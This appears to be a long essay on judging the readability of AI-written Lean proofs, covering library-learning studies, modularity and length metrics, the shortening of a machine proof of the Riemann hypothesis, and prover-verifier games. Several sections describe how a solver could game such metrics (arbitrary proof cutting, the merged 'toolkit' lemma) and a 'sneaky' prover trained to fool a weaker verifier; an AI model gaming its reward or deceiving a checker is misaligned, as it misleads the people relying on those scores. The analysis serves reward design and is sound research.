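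This program looked for repetition, so its definitions got used, whereas language models that build libraries have had trouble producing definitions that are reused. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined LEGO-Prover, a system that stores lemmas for reuse while solving competition problems. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 reached the part of the system that wrote the successful proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Without sharing lemmas between problems, the system solved only one fewer problem in a test on 12 problems.

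Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also reran TroVE, which writes reusable Python functions for mathematics questions. It produced 15 functions and successfully reused them three times in 3,201 questions. The reused functions tested whether a number is prime and whether it is a perfect square. On three of the four subjects they tested, the system was more accurate with reuse switched off.

The test problems may be part of the explanation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied to share much beyond what standard libraries already contain. The models were also weak by current standards. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Some solutions copied a stored lemma, but no stored lemma appeared word for word in two successful solutions. LEGO-Prover used about 6 to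 14 times as much computation per attempt as a simpler system without a library, and with equal budgets the simpler system did about as well or better.

Description length would have penalized these libraries, because every unused lemma adds to the total. Asher and Pellegrino's 2026 census suggests that the problem has become smaller in some AI-written libraries and remains large in others. They measured how much of each library's text belongs to definitions and theorems that the rest of the library uses exactly once. The share is 61% in Atlas, a library from Meta, 51% in CSLib Frontier, which covers theoretical computer science, and 37% and 42% in the other two AI-written libraries. It is 36% and 43% in two smaller libraries where people review every contribution, so on this measure the better AI-written libraries look like the human-reviewed ones.

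Even in Mathlib, 31% of lemmas are used only once. Such a lemma always increases description length, because its name, statement and citation add symbols and save none. A solver rewarded for the shortest total length would therefore replace the citation with the lemma's proof. Mathlib's reviewers kept these lemmas, and a named and stated intermediate step often helps a reader who wants to restate an argument.

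## Modularity: lemmas that carry too much

A developer who wants to keep single-use lemmas could reward modularity instead of total length, by measuring how finely and cleanly a proof divides into parts. But a solver can also raise those scores without making the proof easier to read.

### Using a result without its proof

Avigad (2017) explains in *Modularity in mathematics* that the components of a modular system depend on one another only a little, and only through precise specifications called interfaces. The rest of each component stays hidden. The interface of a theorem is its statement, so anyone can use Fermat's last theorem knowing only what it states and that someone has proved it. Dividing a proof this way lets readers take in a long argument one part at a time and, when they find a mistake, know which part to repair.

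Avigad's example concerns numbers that are congruent modulo m, meaning that their difference is a multiple of m. If x and y are congruent, then so are x³ + 3x + 7 and y³ + 3y + 7. A direct proof writes x as y + mz for some whole number z, multiplies everything out and collects the multiples of m. This calculation would be very tedious with x³⁰ in place of x³. The modular proof first shows that adding and multiplying preserve congruence, and doesn't use z after that. The result then follows for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

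The modular proof is no shorter than the direct one if you count the auxiliary results. Avigad gives no formula for modularity and notes that deciding what to hide takes mathematical judgment.

### Four things a program can count

Software engineers have long used counts that carry over to proofs:

- **Size.** The number of lines or tokens in each part.
- **Links.** The number of other parts that a part refers to directly. Engineers call this coupling and try to keep it low.
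- **Statement size relative to proof size.** A short statement with a long proof hides a lot of detail from its users.
- **Reuse.** The number of other parts that refer to a part.

On several such counts, AI-written libraries look less modular than human-reviewed ones. Asher and Pellegrino found that the median proof is 22 to 49 tokens long in the four AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in the three human-reviewed ones. AI-written theorems also average more intermediate claims inside their proofs, where no other proof can cite them, with 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem compared with 0.21 to 0.64.

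The libraries' different purposes may partly explain the gap. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, has 0.89 claims per theorem. Asher and Pellegrino also leave open whether their statistics track what reviewers mean by quality.

A good library can also have many links. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, analysed 8.4 million dependencies and found 50.9% coupling across namespaces, the named groups contributors sort their results into. Mathlib's logical structure does not follow the divisions that people find natural.

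### Cutting a proof every ten lines

The easiest way to make parts small is to cut a long proof at arbitrary points, and a program can do it. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, built a Lean tactic that turns a block of consecutive proof steps into a separate theorem. If the block proves its goal, the theorem states that goal. If the block only reduces the goal to a new one, the theorem states that the new goal implies the old one. The tactic can cut in the middle of an idea.

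Suppose a solver cuts a 300-line proof into thirty lemmas of ten lines. Halfway through, the proof has established twelve facts that later steps need, so a lemma from the middle may have to list all twelve as assumptions. Its statement is then longer than its proof. A reader can't understand what this lemma is for without reading the fourteen before it.

The cut proof scores well on two of the four measures. Its longest part shrinks from 300 lines to ten, and 29 links are the fewest that can connect thirty parts. The size of each statement relative to its proof reveals the cutting, but the solver can hide this by introducing definitions only to shorten the statements. If `State14` stands for the twelve facts and `State15` for what the lemma proves from them, the lemma can be stated as `State14 → State15`. Reuse is harder to fake by cutting, because each lemma is used only to prove the next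 one.

Asher and Pellegrino found something similar, though milder. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, the two AI-written libraries with the most single-use text, most single-use declarations form chains, which divide proofs into steps that no other proof shares. The median theorem statement is also longer in AI-written libraries, at 44 to 49 tokens compared with 31 to 35.

Fu and colleagues warn that counting new lemmas "may reward fake modularity". They use the extracted theorems only as temporary material, from which a language model designs more general lemmas. The system then rebuilds the proof around those lemmas.

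One of their examples is a 1968 Putnam competition problem, which asks for a proof that no sequence of compact sets of rational numbers (compactness is a technical kind of smallness) has the property that every compact set of rationals lies inside one of them. The proof picks a point near 0 outside each set in the sequence, then shows that these points, together with 0, form a compact set that none of the sets contains.

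Claude Code, using a standard refactoring command, moved the compactness argument into a lemma that applies only to rational numbers, the limit 0 and distances of 1/(n + 1). It largely copied the old proof, and the total length went from 86 lines to 84. Fu and colleagues' system instead found two general lemmas. One states that a sequence converges to x if its n-th point always lies within 1/(n + 1) of x. With that lemma, compactness follows from a single citation of Mathlib, and the total length is 52 lines.

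In this file, the main proof uses the specialised lemma and each general lemma once, so counting reuse can't tell them apart. Trying the lemmas on theorems the solver has never seen might. Fu and colleagues rely on another model of human taste, a language model that scores proofs against a written rubric. Its preferences matched those of human reviewers on 75% of 28 problems.

In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja and colleagues optimize a formula for modularity that counts how many new goals (claims still to prove) a proof's steps create. Splitting a proof creates such goals whether or not the split falls at a natural boundary.

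### Four facts in one lemma

A solver can raise reuse by joining lemmas that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose it needs four facts:

1. m + m is even.
2. 2xy is at most x² + y².
3. Reversing a list does not change its length.
4. If p implies q, then "not q" implies "not p".

Four later theorems each use two of these facts, and each fact serves two of the theorems. The natural arrangement has four lemmas. This version has one:

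```lean
def Claim : Nat → Prop
  | 1 => ∀ m : Nat, IsEven (m + m)
  | 2 => ∀ x y : Int, 2 * (x * y) ≤ x * x + y * y
  | 3 => ∀ s : List Nat, s.reverse.length = s.length
  | 4 => ∀ p q : Prop, (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p)
  | _ => True

theorem toolkit (k : Nat) : Claim k := by
  unfold Claim; split
  · intro m; exact ⟨m, by omega⟩
  · intro x y; nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
  · intro s; simp
  · intro p q h hq hp; exact hq (h hp)
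  · trivial
```

The definition assigns one fact to each number from 1 to 4 and the trivial statement `True` to every other number. The theorem states that `Claim k` holds for every k. The `split` tactic creates one goal for each case, and one line proves each of them. A later proof that uses the fact about lists cites `toolkit 3`.

The table compares the two versions. Its last row assumes that each fact rests on ten library results of its own.

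| Measure | Four lemmas | `toolkit` | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from the later theorems to the lemmas | 8 | 4 | `toolkit` |
| Theorems that use each lemma | 2 | 4 | `toolkit` |
| Tokens in each lemma's statement | 9 to 21 | 2 | `toolkit` |
| Parts longer than ten lines | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| Tokens in each statement after unfolding `Claim` | 9 to 21 | 79 | Four lemmas |
| Library results behind each later theorem | 20 | 40 | Four lemmas |

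The reader gains nothing from the merged version. Someone who comes across `toolkit 3` has to look up `Claim`, find the third case and ignore the others. Before the merge, the reader could at least tell from the name `double_even` what the lemma was about.

The usual count of links misses the problem because it includes only direct links. Avigad says that discussions of modularity generally focus on these, since an intermediate result is meant to manage whatever lies beneath it. If indirect links are counted too, each later theorem now depends on the material behind all four facts, although it uses only two. The merged version is also a few dozen tokens longer, so description length penalizes it, but this penalty would hardly matter if the four proofs were long.

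Unfolding the statement exposes the trick, but it would also penalize good mathematics. Avigad's own treatment of congruence begins with a proposition that lists five facts about divisibility, which belong together because they all describe the same relation.

A measure could therefore check whether the cases share any defined terms, a crude version of what engineers call cohesion. The four cases of `Claim` share none, but a solver could add `∧ IsEven 0`, which is true and easy to prove, to each case so that they all mention `IsEven`. It could inflate reuse further by citing `toolkit 7` in unrelated proofs. That citation proves only `True`, but a program would count it as a use.

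`toolkit` is an invented example, and the faults documented by Asher and Pellegrino and by Fu and colleagues are less extreme. The systems they studied had little reason to produce worse ones, because nothing rewarded those systems for reuse or for having few links.

### Code metrics and what programmers understand

Software research has tested whether such measures track understanding even when nobody is gaming them. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) examined 121 metrics, of which 105 describe the code, 11 its documentation and five the programmer's experience or the popularity of the external code involved. The code metrics include length, the number of parameters and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code and grows with every `if` and loop.

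The team took 50 Java methods (named blocks of code) of about 30 to 70 lines from ten software systems, choosing methods that differed as much as possible on the metrics. 63 students and professional developers read up to eight methods each, producing 444 evaluations. They could look up other code in the project and search the web. Those who said they understood a method then answered three questions about it without seeing it, covering the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call to other code in the project, and the purpose of an external component.

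After removing metrics that nearly duplicated others, the team had 73 left. The strongest correlation between any of them and any measure of understanding had an absolute value of 0.16, where 0.3 counts as medium. For 51 of the 73, every correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value. Combining metrics in a linear model helped somewhat, giving predictions that correlated at 0.36 with a score that combined correct answers and speed. But the best model for predicting whether a reader would answer at least two questions correctly was still wrong a third of the time.

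In about a fifth of the evaluations, participants thought they had understood the method but got at most one answer right. Asking people whether code is clear would have missed these cases.

Most participants were students, and the methods were all of moderate length, so the metrics might do better at distinguishing a 30-line method from a 3,000-line one. Understanding depended slightly more on the reader than on the code, which limits how well any measure of the text alone can predict it. But *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, which repeated a different experiment in another country, also failed to confirm the link between code metrics and understanding that the original had suggested.

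An eye-tracking experiment shows why part size is a poor guide to readability. In *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) gave 32 beginners eight small programs, half with the main calculation in its own named method and half with it left in place. For two tasks, including computing a factorial, the separate method cut the time spent on the relevant lines by 70% to 79%. For three others, including the area of a square, it more than doubled that time, because readers kept looking back and forth between the call and the method, despite good names. Moving code into a method makes the parts smaller, but it helps only if the calculation is hard enough to be worth naming.

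Chand, Kilic and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs*, had five small language models split up 840 Python programs. With the two most reliable models, the average method shrank from 12.1 lines to about six, and cyclomatic complexity fell from 4.6 to about 3.4.

Nine developers then rated the original versions of five programs and rewrites by three of the models, on a scale from −2 to 2. For how easy the code was to understand, the originals averaged −0.13 and the rewrites averaged between 0.87 and 1.18, depending on the model. So the rewrites scored better than the cluttered originals on both the metrics and the developers' ratings.

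The developers did not prefer the rewrites that scored best on the metrics. DeepSeek-Coder wrote shorter and less complex methods than CodeQwen1.5 and passed more tests (83% compared with 64%), but the developers found CodeQwen1.5's code easier to understand and were more willing to accept it. The sample is small, and the developers agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a crude measure that can separate cluttered code from tidy code but ranks tidy versions poorly.

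Llama 3.2's code had the lowest complexity but passed only about a third of the tests. Much of it was simple because it was incomplete. Formal proofs can't be simplified this way in Lean, which rejects incomplete proofs.

Other studies measure complexity but don't settle whether readers benefit. *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) found that models usually produced code with lower cyclomatic complexity than human developers did, though the difference was not statistically significant. For one kind of rewrite, the models' code was more than three times as complex as the developers' code. A review, *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026), describes a study in which repeated rewriting lowered complexity across whole projects, but also reports that models often misunderstand what developers intended.

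### What Lean enforces about a statement

One reply is that these software results understate what formal proof can offer, because Lean enforces the boundaries between parts. A programmer can write code that doesn't match its comment, but a Lean proof must prove exactly the stated theorem. A later proof can cite that theorem only by supplying objects of the right types and a proof of every assumption, and it can't depend on how the theorem was proved. If a solver cites `toolkit 3` where it needs a fact about even numbers, Lean rejects the proof.

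This protection covers `toolkit` completely. The lemma is true, its statement is accurate, and nobody can misuse it. But Lean does not check whether a statement concerns one subject or whether a person could keep it in mind. Lean also fully enforces the interface of each lemma from the arbitrarily cut proof, with all twelve assumptions listed.

The protection is weaker for definitions. Avigad points out that a function's type may specify only that it takes two natural numbers and returns a third. Addition, multiplication and the greatest common divisor all have this type, so Lean would accept any of them under the name `add`. The version of `IsEven` with `≤` has the same type as the correct one. Only theorems about a definition can establish what it means, and a reader has to check that those theorems are sufficient to do so.

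Lean also lets an author mark a declaration private, so that other files cannot use it. Asher and Pellegrino found that 14% to 37% of declarations in AI-written libraries were private, compared with 1% to 4% in human-reviewed ones. Private lemmas give users of a library less to look through, but users can't reuse them in their own proofs.

One project described in the thread Buzzard started on the Lean forum looks well organized but is hard to trust. Eric Vergo, who describes himself as an amateur, spent about 100 hours having Claude Code write more than 3,000 lines of Lean in ten files, along with documentation, a dependency graph and a research paper. Lean accepts the proof, but Vergo had "little to no confidence" that it accurately expressed the known mathematical relationship it was supposed to.

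Kim Morrison responded by proposing a standard for AI-written projects whose main theorem can be stated using only definitions from Mathlib. One file would contain only the statement of that theorem and import nothing outside Mathlib. A second file would contain only the proof, which could use the rest of the project. The second file would use a Lean feature that keeps imports private, so anyone who loaded it would see only two new declarations, however large the project was.

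Under this arrangement, a reviewer could check what the project proves by reading a few lines, but would still have to read the files behind the theorem to learn why it is true.

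## Shortening the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

We can test these arguments on the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026 without a paper. Five days later Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published two far shorter versions he had made with colleagues and Claude.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the distribution of the primes. It states that the function equals 0 only at the negative even integers and at points with real part 1/2. Alpöge and Claude also proved the same kind of statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

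### A long proof in small files

Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules (Lean files) compiled without errors on the day the proof was released. A checker called con-leche then accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Joachim Breitner had only just created con-leche, which is itself formally verified, and describes its development in *Riemann con leche* (2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.

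A person who read one line per second, without ever stopping to think, would need about 600 eight-hour days.

Dividing the proof into files didn't make it easier to read. An interactive map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, gives the total as 17,374,215 lines, an average of 99 per module. Every module except `Main.lean`, which proves the final theorems, is imported by at least one other, so none looks unused. The proof would do well on a score that rewards many small, connected parts. But the longest chain of imports runs through 203 modules, and only one file in the archive contains comments, according to Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

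Nobody had pushed for a short proof. Alpöge expected from the start that others would simplify the argument massively, and thought he might have made odd choices in it. He first explained the missing paper by saying that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and said the true length was 60,000 pages. Since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, Alpöge wrote, "I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", and he added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". The text he had first described as 250,000 pages long includes, near its beginning, the statement that a real number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2.

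Those remarks show that a page count means little here, since the same mathematics could fill 60,000 pages or four times as many. The evidence that the Lean code was itself inflated comes from the attempts to shorten it, not from these remarks, which are only about pages.

### Unfolding the proof and folding it again

Volunteers made the first attempt with a project called rh-trim, which set out to map the proof and shrink it by deleting code that the final theorems never use. Jay reports that this could remove at most about 8%, and that the reduced version never compiled. Removing useless tactics had saved about as little in Gu and colleagues' competition proofs.

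The volunteers also found out why so little could be removed. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib doesn't contain. A program that deletes unused code has to keep these tools, however wastefully Claude built them, because the argument uses them. The final argument was wasteful too. If the 6.6% refers to lines, it has more than a million, about fifteen times as many as Sernau's entire compact edition.

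Sernau said he couldn't disclose much about his method, but he outlined it. He replaced definitions with what they stand for until he had one long, flat proof, looked for places to simplify it, and then packed the result into definitions again. This let him simplify across the boundaries between modules.

The three-line example shows why file boundaries matter. Suppose one file defines `IsEven`, a second proves `double_even` for every m, a third derives `six_even` from it, and a fourth uses only the fact that 6 = 2 × 3. All four files are in use, so an automatic cleaner keeps them. Once the names are expanded, the fourth file needs only a single multiplication, and the other three can be deleted. Someone checking one file at a time would miss this, because each file is fine on its own.

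Aksenov and colleagues found that Mathlib's theorems are so long when fully unfolded that Sernau can't have unfolded everything. He presumably unfolded only some layers.

Shortening some parts of the proof required new mathematics. Sernau's example was the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in algebraic number theory, which the new version avoids entirely. Tidying the old argument would not have achieved this, since it may already have been as short as its approach allowed.

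Repacking the proof is the step that could introduce a Goodhart effect, because it requires choosing new definitions. Choosing them only to shorten the proof can produce a mess like the one Vyskočil and colleagues reported. Sernau's outline doesn't cover how the team and Claude chose theirs. Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, while the people gave directions and suggestions.

The team doesn't seem to have shortened the proof by increasing the computation needed to compile it, which ProofOptimizer sometimes did. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. The new version takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory if Mathlib is already compiled. These are total times, and individual steps may still have become slower or harder to follow.

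### One edition for length, another for readers

Sernau's repository, *grh-lean*, contains a compact edition written to use as little code as possible and a readable edition with extensive documentation and navigation guides. Both prove the same five theorems as the original.

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 17,374,215 | about 477,000 | about 113,000 |
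| Lines of code only | about 15 million | about 300,000 | about 76,000 |
| Modules | 175,187 | 801 | 792 |
| All lines per module | 99 | 595 | 143 |

Sernau's figure of 15 million probably leaves out blank lines. On that basis, the compact edition is about 200 times shorter than the original. Counting every line in both gives a factor of about 150, and dividing the original's full count by the compact edition's code alone gives about 230, so reported reductions vary with which lines are counted.

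Independent checks support these sizes and the claim that nothing was lost. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled the compact edition on 26 November and found 794 modules, two more than Jay's count of files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the five statements are identical to the originals and that six checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland checked both editions.

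More than 99% of the original's lines were therefore not needed to be certain of the result. Cutting length was a crude aim, but it helped here because nobody had tried it before. At one line per second, a person could read the compact edition in about four working days instead of 600. They might still not understand it, but they could at least try.

The minimum is probably below 76,000 lines. Jay quotes the developer jychang, who had been rewriting the proof with one AI agent on a $100 subscription when Sernau's version appeared. This developer estimated that 35,000 lines covered about 70% of the proof. At that rate the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines, though the last 30% may well be the hardest.

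The strongest evidence against using length as the only target is that the team wrote a longer edition for human readers. The same people, using the same AI, had a version with 76,000 lines of code but also published one with 300,000, and they had nothing to gain from the extra length except readability. Documentation accounts for some of the difference in total size, but the code alone is four times as long. The readable edition also has by far the longest modules, so a reward for small files would rank it last, behind even the original.

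It is unclear how much of the fourfold difference in line count helps a reader. The compact edition might be shorter partly because it crowds several tactics onto one line. The rest of the difference could come from omitted intermediate claims, or from general lemmas that the readable edition states separately. These causes affect a reader very differently, but line counts can't distinguish between them.

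The team's judgment is also untested, because no study has compared readers of the two editions. Such a study would have to give both groups the same documentation, since otherwise the longer edition might do better because of its guides rather than its code. It would also need readers who know the subject, who are scarce. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some of the difficulty is therefore in the mathematics and would remain even in a perfectly written account.

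A 200-fold reduction was possible because the original was so bloated, which makes it weak evidence of how readable the proof would be after another 200-fold reduction. The compact edition may already be past the point where shortening helps. When Jay wrote, no mathematician had read the new proof in full, and it had no accompanying paper.

Jay suggests that a paper of under 1,300 pages is now within reach. The estimate starts from 250,000 pages for the written version, a figure that comes from Alpöge's joke, and scales it down in proportion to the Lean code. Starting from 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 300. Neither number is a good forecast, because compact Lean leaves out much that a paper would have to explain.

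### What the human guides add

People began writing guides to the proof within a day of its release. An illustrated website, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and reduces it to three steps:

1. An arithmetic estimate bounds certain sums over primes from above.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would violate this bound.
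3. A known symmetry of the functions, which reflects zeros across the line where the real part is 1/2, rules out zeros on the other side.

The sum for y adds up (y/n − 1) log p over every n up to y that is a power of a prime p. The total is close to y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ ≈ 0.577, which is about 12.24 million at y = 1,000,000. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error in this estimate stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π, so at y = 1,000,000 it must lie between about −44 and 48. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would make the error grow faster than √y.

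The arithmetic estimate is the hard part. It bounds a combination of such errors by x^(1/2 + 9ε), for arbitrarily small ε. The bound applies only from above and only for x in certain ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2), but such ranges exist for arbitrarily large Y, and this is enough for the proof. Alpöge and Claude prove the estimate using chains of about √x theta lifts, which are operations that carry functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another.

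A reader can take in this outline in a few minutes, but a length score would not reward writing it, because it proves nothing. The theorems depend on roughly 1.5 million Lean declarations. The website also links 107 of these to their places in the outline, and choosing which ones to link requires a judgment about what matters.

Its makers also checked the analytic steps separately in Lean, with the arithmetic estimate as an explicit assumption. This is modularity in Avigad's sense, because someone who knows analysis can study why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis without opening the code that proves the estimate. Nobody could have told from the counts of modules, links or lines that this was the right place to divide the proof.

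Rubinstein is writing a guide that is closer to a paper. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write it, and aims for the style of classical analytic number theory. The guide covers the zeta function but not the other L-functions. It works in full through the simplest case, which comes from the lemniscate (a figure-eight curve), and lists the published results that the Lean code relies on.

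These choices make the proof score worse on the readability measures. A worked special case, for example, adds pages and proves nothing beyond the general argument, so a solver rewarded for brevity would delete it. But it may be the most useful part of the text for someone meeting the construction for the first time.

The guide is unfinished. Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. The two estimates follow from theorems in the literature, but the guide only reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. It also states which inputs it takes from the Lean code. Since a reader can see exactly which steps are missing, the gaps do less harm than if the guide glossed over them.

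A written guide can disagree with the formal proof, a risk that Alpöge's Lean-only release avoided. Torres describes an October 2026 paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the Lean proof released with it. Lean's approval of the formal proof therefore gave no assurance about the text that people were reading. A guide written with three AI systems could likewise be wrong where the Lean proof is right, and no checker would catch the errors. Links from each step to the source, like those on the illustrated website, at least let a careful reader compare the two.

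The newest account, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2 December 2026), builds on the original proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz works with a sum over inert primes, which remain prime in a larger number system. Among the whole-number combinations of 1 and i, for example, 3 stays prime, but 5 does not, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Holtz needs only a one-sided bound on an average of this sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and shows that a zero in the forbidden region would still be detectable there.

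Holtz's paper shows that someone has already reused the ideas, which is a better sign of readability than any line count. But Holtz does not derive the arithmetic bound that completes the argument, and Rubinstein's main inequality still rests on unproved hypotheses. Both accounts explain the analysis, which the illustrated website describes as well understood, but neither fully explains the arithmetic estimate, which contains most of the new ideas.

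## Measures that are harder to satisfy with unreadable output

The readable edition of the Riemann proof has four times as much code as the compact one, so any measure that treats shorter code as more readable ranks them incorrectly. A better measure would rank the readable edition higher, even after a solver had trained on that measure.

A readability measure is hard to game to the degree that the easiest way to score well on it is to write readable output. The easiest way is the one a solver can find with the least search or training. Suppose a solver has to halve the length of a 1,400-line proof. If the measure counts lines, the easiest method is to put two tactics on every line, which doesn't help the reader. If it counts Lean tokens, putting more tactics on each line doesn't improve the score, and the easiest method is probably to delete unnecessary steps, which does help. Once those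 steps are gone, the next easiest way to save tokens may be to replace the argument with a call to a search tactic.

How well a measure resists gaming depends on how high a score the developers demand, so limiting optimization pressure helps with any measure. It also depends on the solver's strength, since a weak solver may never find a way to score well with unreadable output.

### Repairs to length

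The most direct fix is for developers to freeze one release of Mathlib and count every token the solver writes beyond it, including definitions, lemma statements and any tactics of its own. The solver then can't lower its count by moving an argument into uncounted text. The release has to stay frozen, because a solver that could add to the library between proofs could reuse its old arguments without having their tokens counted. Even then, a definition that recurs often enough lowers the total whether or not it is meaningful, and a library tactic counts as one token however much it does.

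Developers could instead ban new definitions, so that the solver can use only the library's vocabulary. That removes `Claim`, `State14` and the chain leading to `d20`, but it also removes much of what makes mathematics compressible. Aksenov and colleagues prove that a finite stock of names can shorten written numbers by at most a constant factor. With names for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, writing 999,999 takes 1,026 symbols. Adding names for 10,000 and 100,000 reduces that to 54.

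It is less clear how much a ban would lengthen proofs. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* listed a basic version of this question as open: whether allowing new abbreviations ever shortens proofs in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") by more than a polynomial factor. Either way, the ban is too strict, since a person writing a readable proof would often introduce a name. It works better when it covers only the statement of the main theorem, as in Kim Morrison's proposed standard.

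Penalizing unfolding and computation targets the work that a short text leaves to others. For computation, developers could use heartbeats, as in the variant of ProofOptimizer that selected for fast checking. For unfolding, they could add a penalty each time a proof relies on the inside of a definition instead of a theorem about it. Proofs that use the real numbers would then get a small penalty, while proofs that use the irregular version of `d20` would get a large one.

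The penalty for unfolding also applies to `toolkit`, the lemma that packs four unrelated facts into one, because every proof that uses it has to unfold `Claim`. Four separate lemmas would need no unfolding, so in this case the readable version scores better.

An opaque call to `omega`, such as the one that proved x ≤ −449, satisfies all of these repaired measures because it is short, fast and free of new definitions. Gu and colleagues note that their method works with any measure that a program can compute from the proof. A developer could therefore use a repaired length, and the model would search for the `omega` calls that still satisfy it.

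### Lemmas that help with unseen theorems

A lemma that helps with theorems its author never had in mind probably expresses something general. Developers could score a solver's lemmas by how much they help a fixed prover with theorems the solver has not seen.

Cutting a long proof at arbitrary points doesn't raise this score, because a lemma that leads from `State14` to `State15` helps with only one proof. The solver also can't raise the score by writing theorems that cite its own lemmas. That could work on the score Aksenov and colleagues suggest, which resembles Google's PageRank and credits an entry for supporting other valuable entries.

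A rough model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* shows how the score would penalize clutter. The time a prover needs grows approximately like bᵐ, where m is the length of the shortest proof and b is the effective number of options at each step. Suppose a new lemma shortens a proof from 30 steps to 25 but raises b from 2 to 2.1, because it is one more thing to try at every step. The search becomes about nine times faster. If the lemma did not shorten the proof, the search would become about four times slower. A library full of lemmas that rarely help would therefore lose points, even though the score does not count lemmas directly.

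The score needs new theorems. The same essay proposes sampling problems from a simply defined class, such as equations to solve in whole numbers, which never runs out and which the solver can prepare for only by learning general methods.

The weakness is that the fixed prover is a machine, so a lemma can score well because its statement happens to suit the prover's search procedure, even if no person would think of stating it. `omega` would also score very well, since it proves many theorems that its developers never saw. People find it useful too, but it doesn't show them why a particular result is true.

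### Putting a weaker model in the reader's place

None of these measures tests whether anyone has understood the text. Developers can come closer to testing this by giving the output to a weaker model and scoring how well it can, for example, check the argument for errors, fill in removed steps, or answer questions about the text.

Developers could give a weak prover each of the two proofs that squares of numbers below 100 leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, then ask it to prove the same theorem without the bound of 100. The parity proof contains everything the weak prover needs, while the far shorter check of 100 cases contains nothing it can use.

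The score should be how much better the weak model does with the proof than without it, or the solver will get credit for problems the weak model could already solve. Developers should also choose the questions after the solver has finished writing, so that it can't include the answers in the proof.

A weaker model can be a competent reader. In ProofRank, GPT-OSS-120B solved only 41% of the competition problems, yet Petrov and colleagues used it to judge whether solutions by much stronger models were correct and complete. They compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4, settled disagreements by hand, and found it was right 93.5% of the time. It had the correct final answers, which makes the job easier.

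### Prover-verifier games

The best evidence on training a solver against a weaker reader comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, has a strong "prover", which is the solver, and a weak "verifier", which is a machine reader that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. It aims at two properties:

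- **Completeness.** The solver writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects incorrect solutions, even from a solver of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main experiment had used about a thousandth of the solver's training compute. The tasks were grade-school word problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues gave half the problems to the solver and half to the verifier, so that the two never trained on the same one. Each round had the following steps:

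1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training examples are half correct and half incorrect, and they come from the original solver and the solvers of all earlier rounds.
2. The solver trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier. A prompt tells it to be either "helpful" and write correct solutions, or "sneaky" and write wrong solutions that look right.
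3. The new solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round. Both models then start again from their original weights, so only the examples carry over.

The reward in step 2 compares each solution with the others in its batch. Suppose the solver writes four helpful solutions and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and −2, for an average of 0.5. The two below average receive −1 even if they are correct. If the one that scored 1 is correct, it receives 0.5, its margin over the average. If the one that scored 3 is wrong, it receives −2.5. A helpful solver therefore loses the most points for a convincing mistake, but it also loses points for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier.

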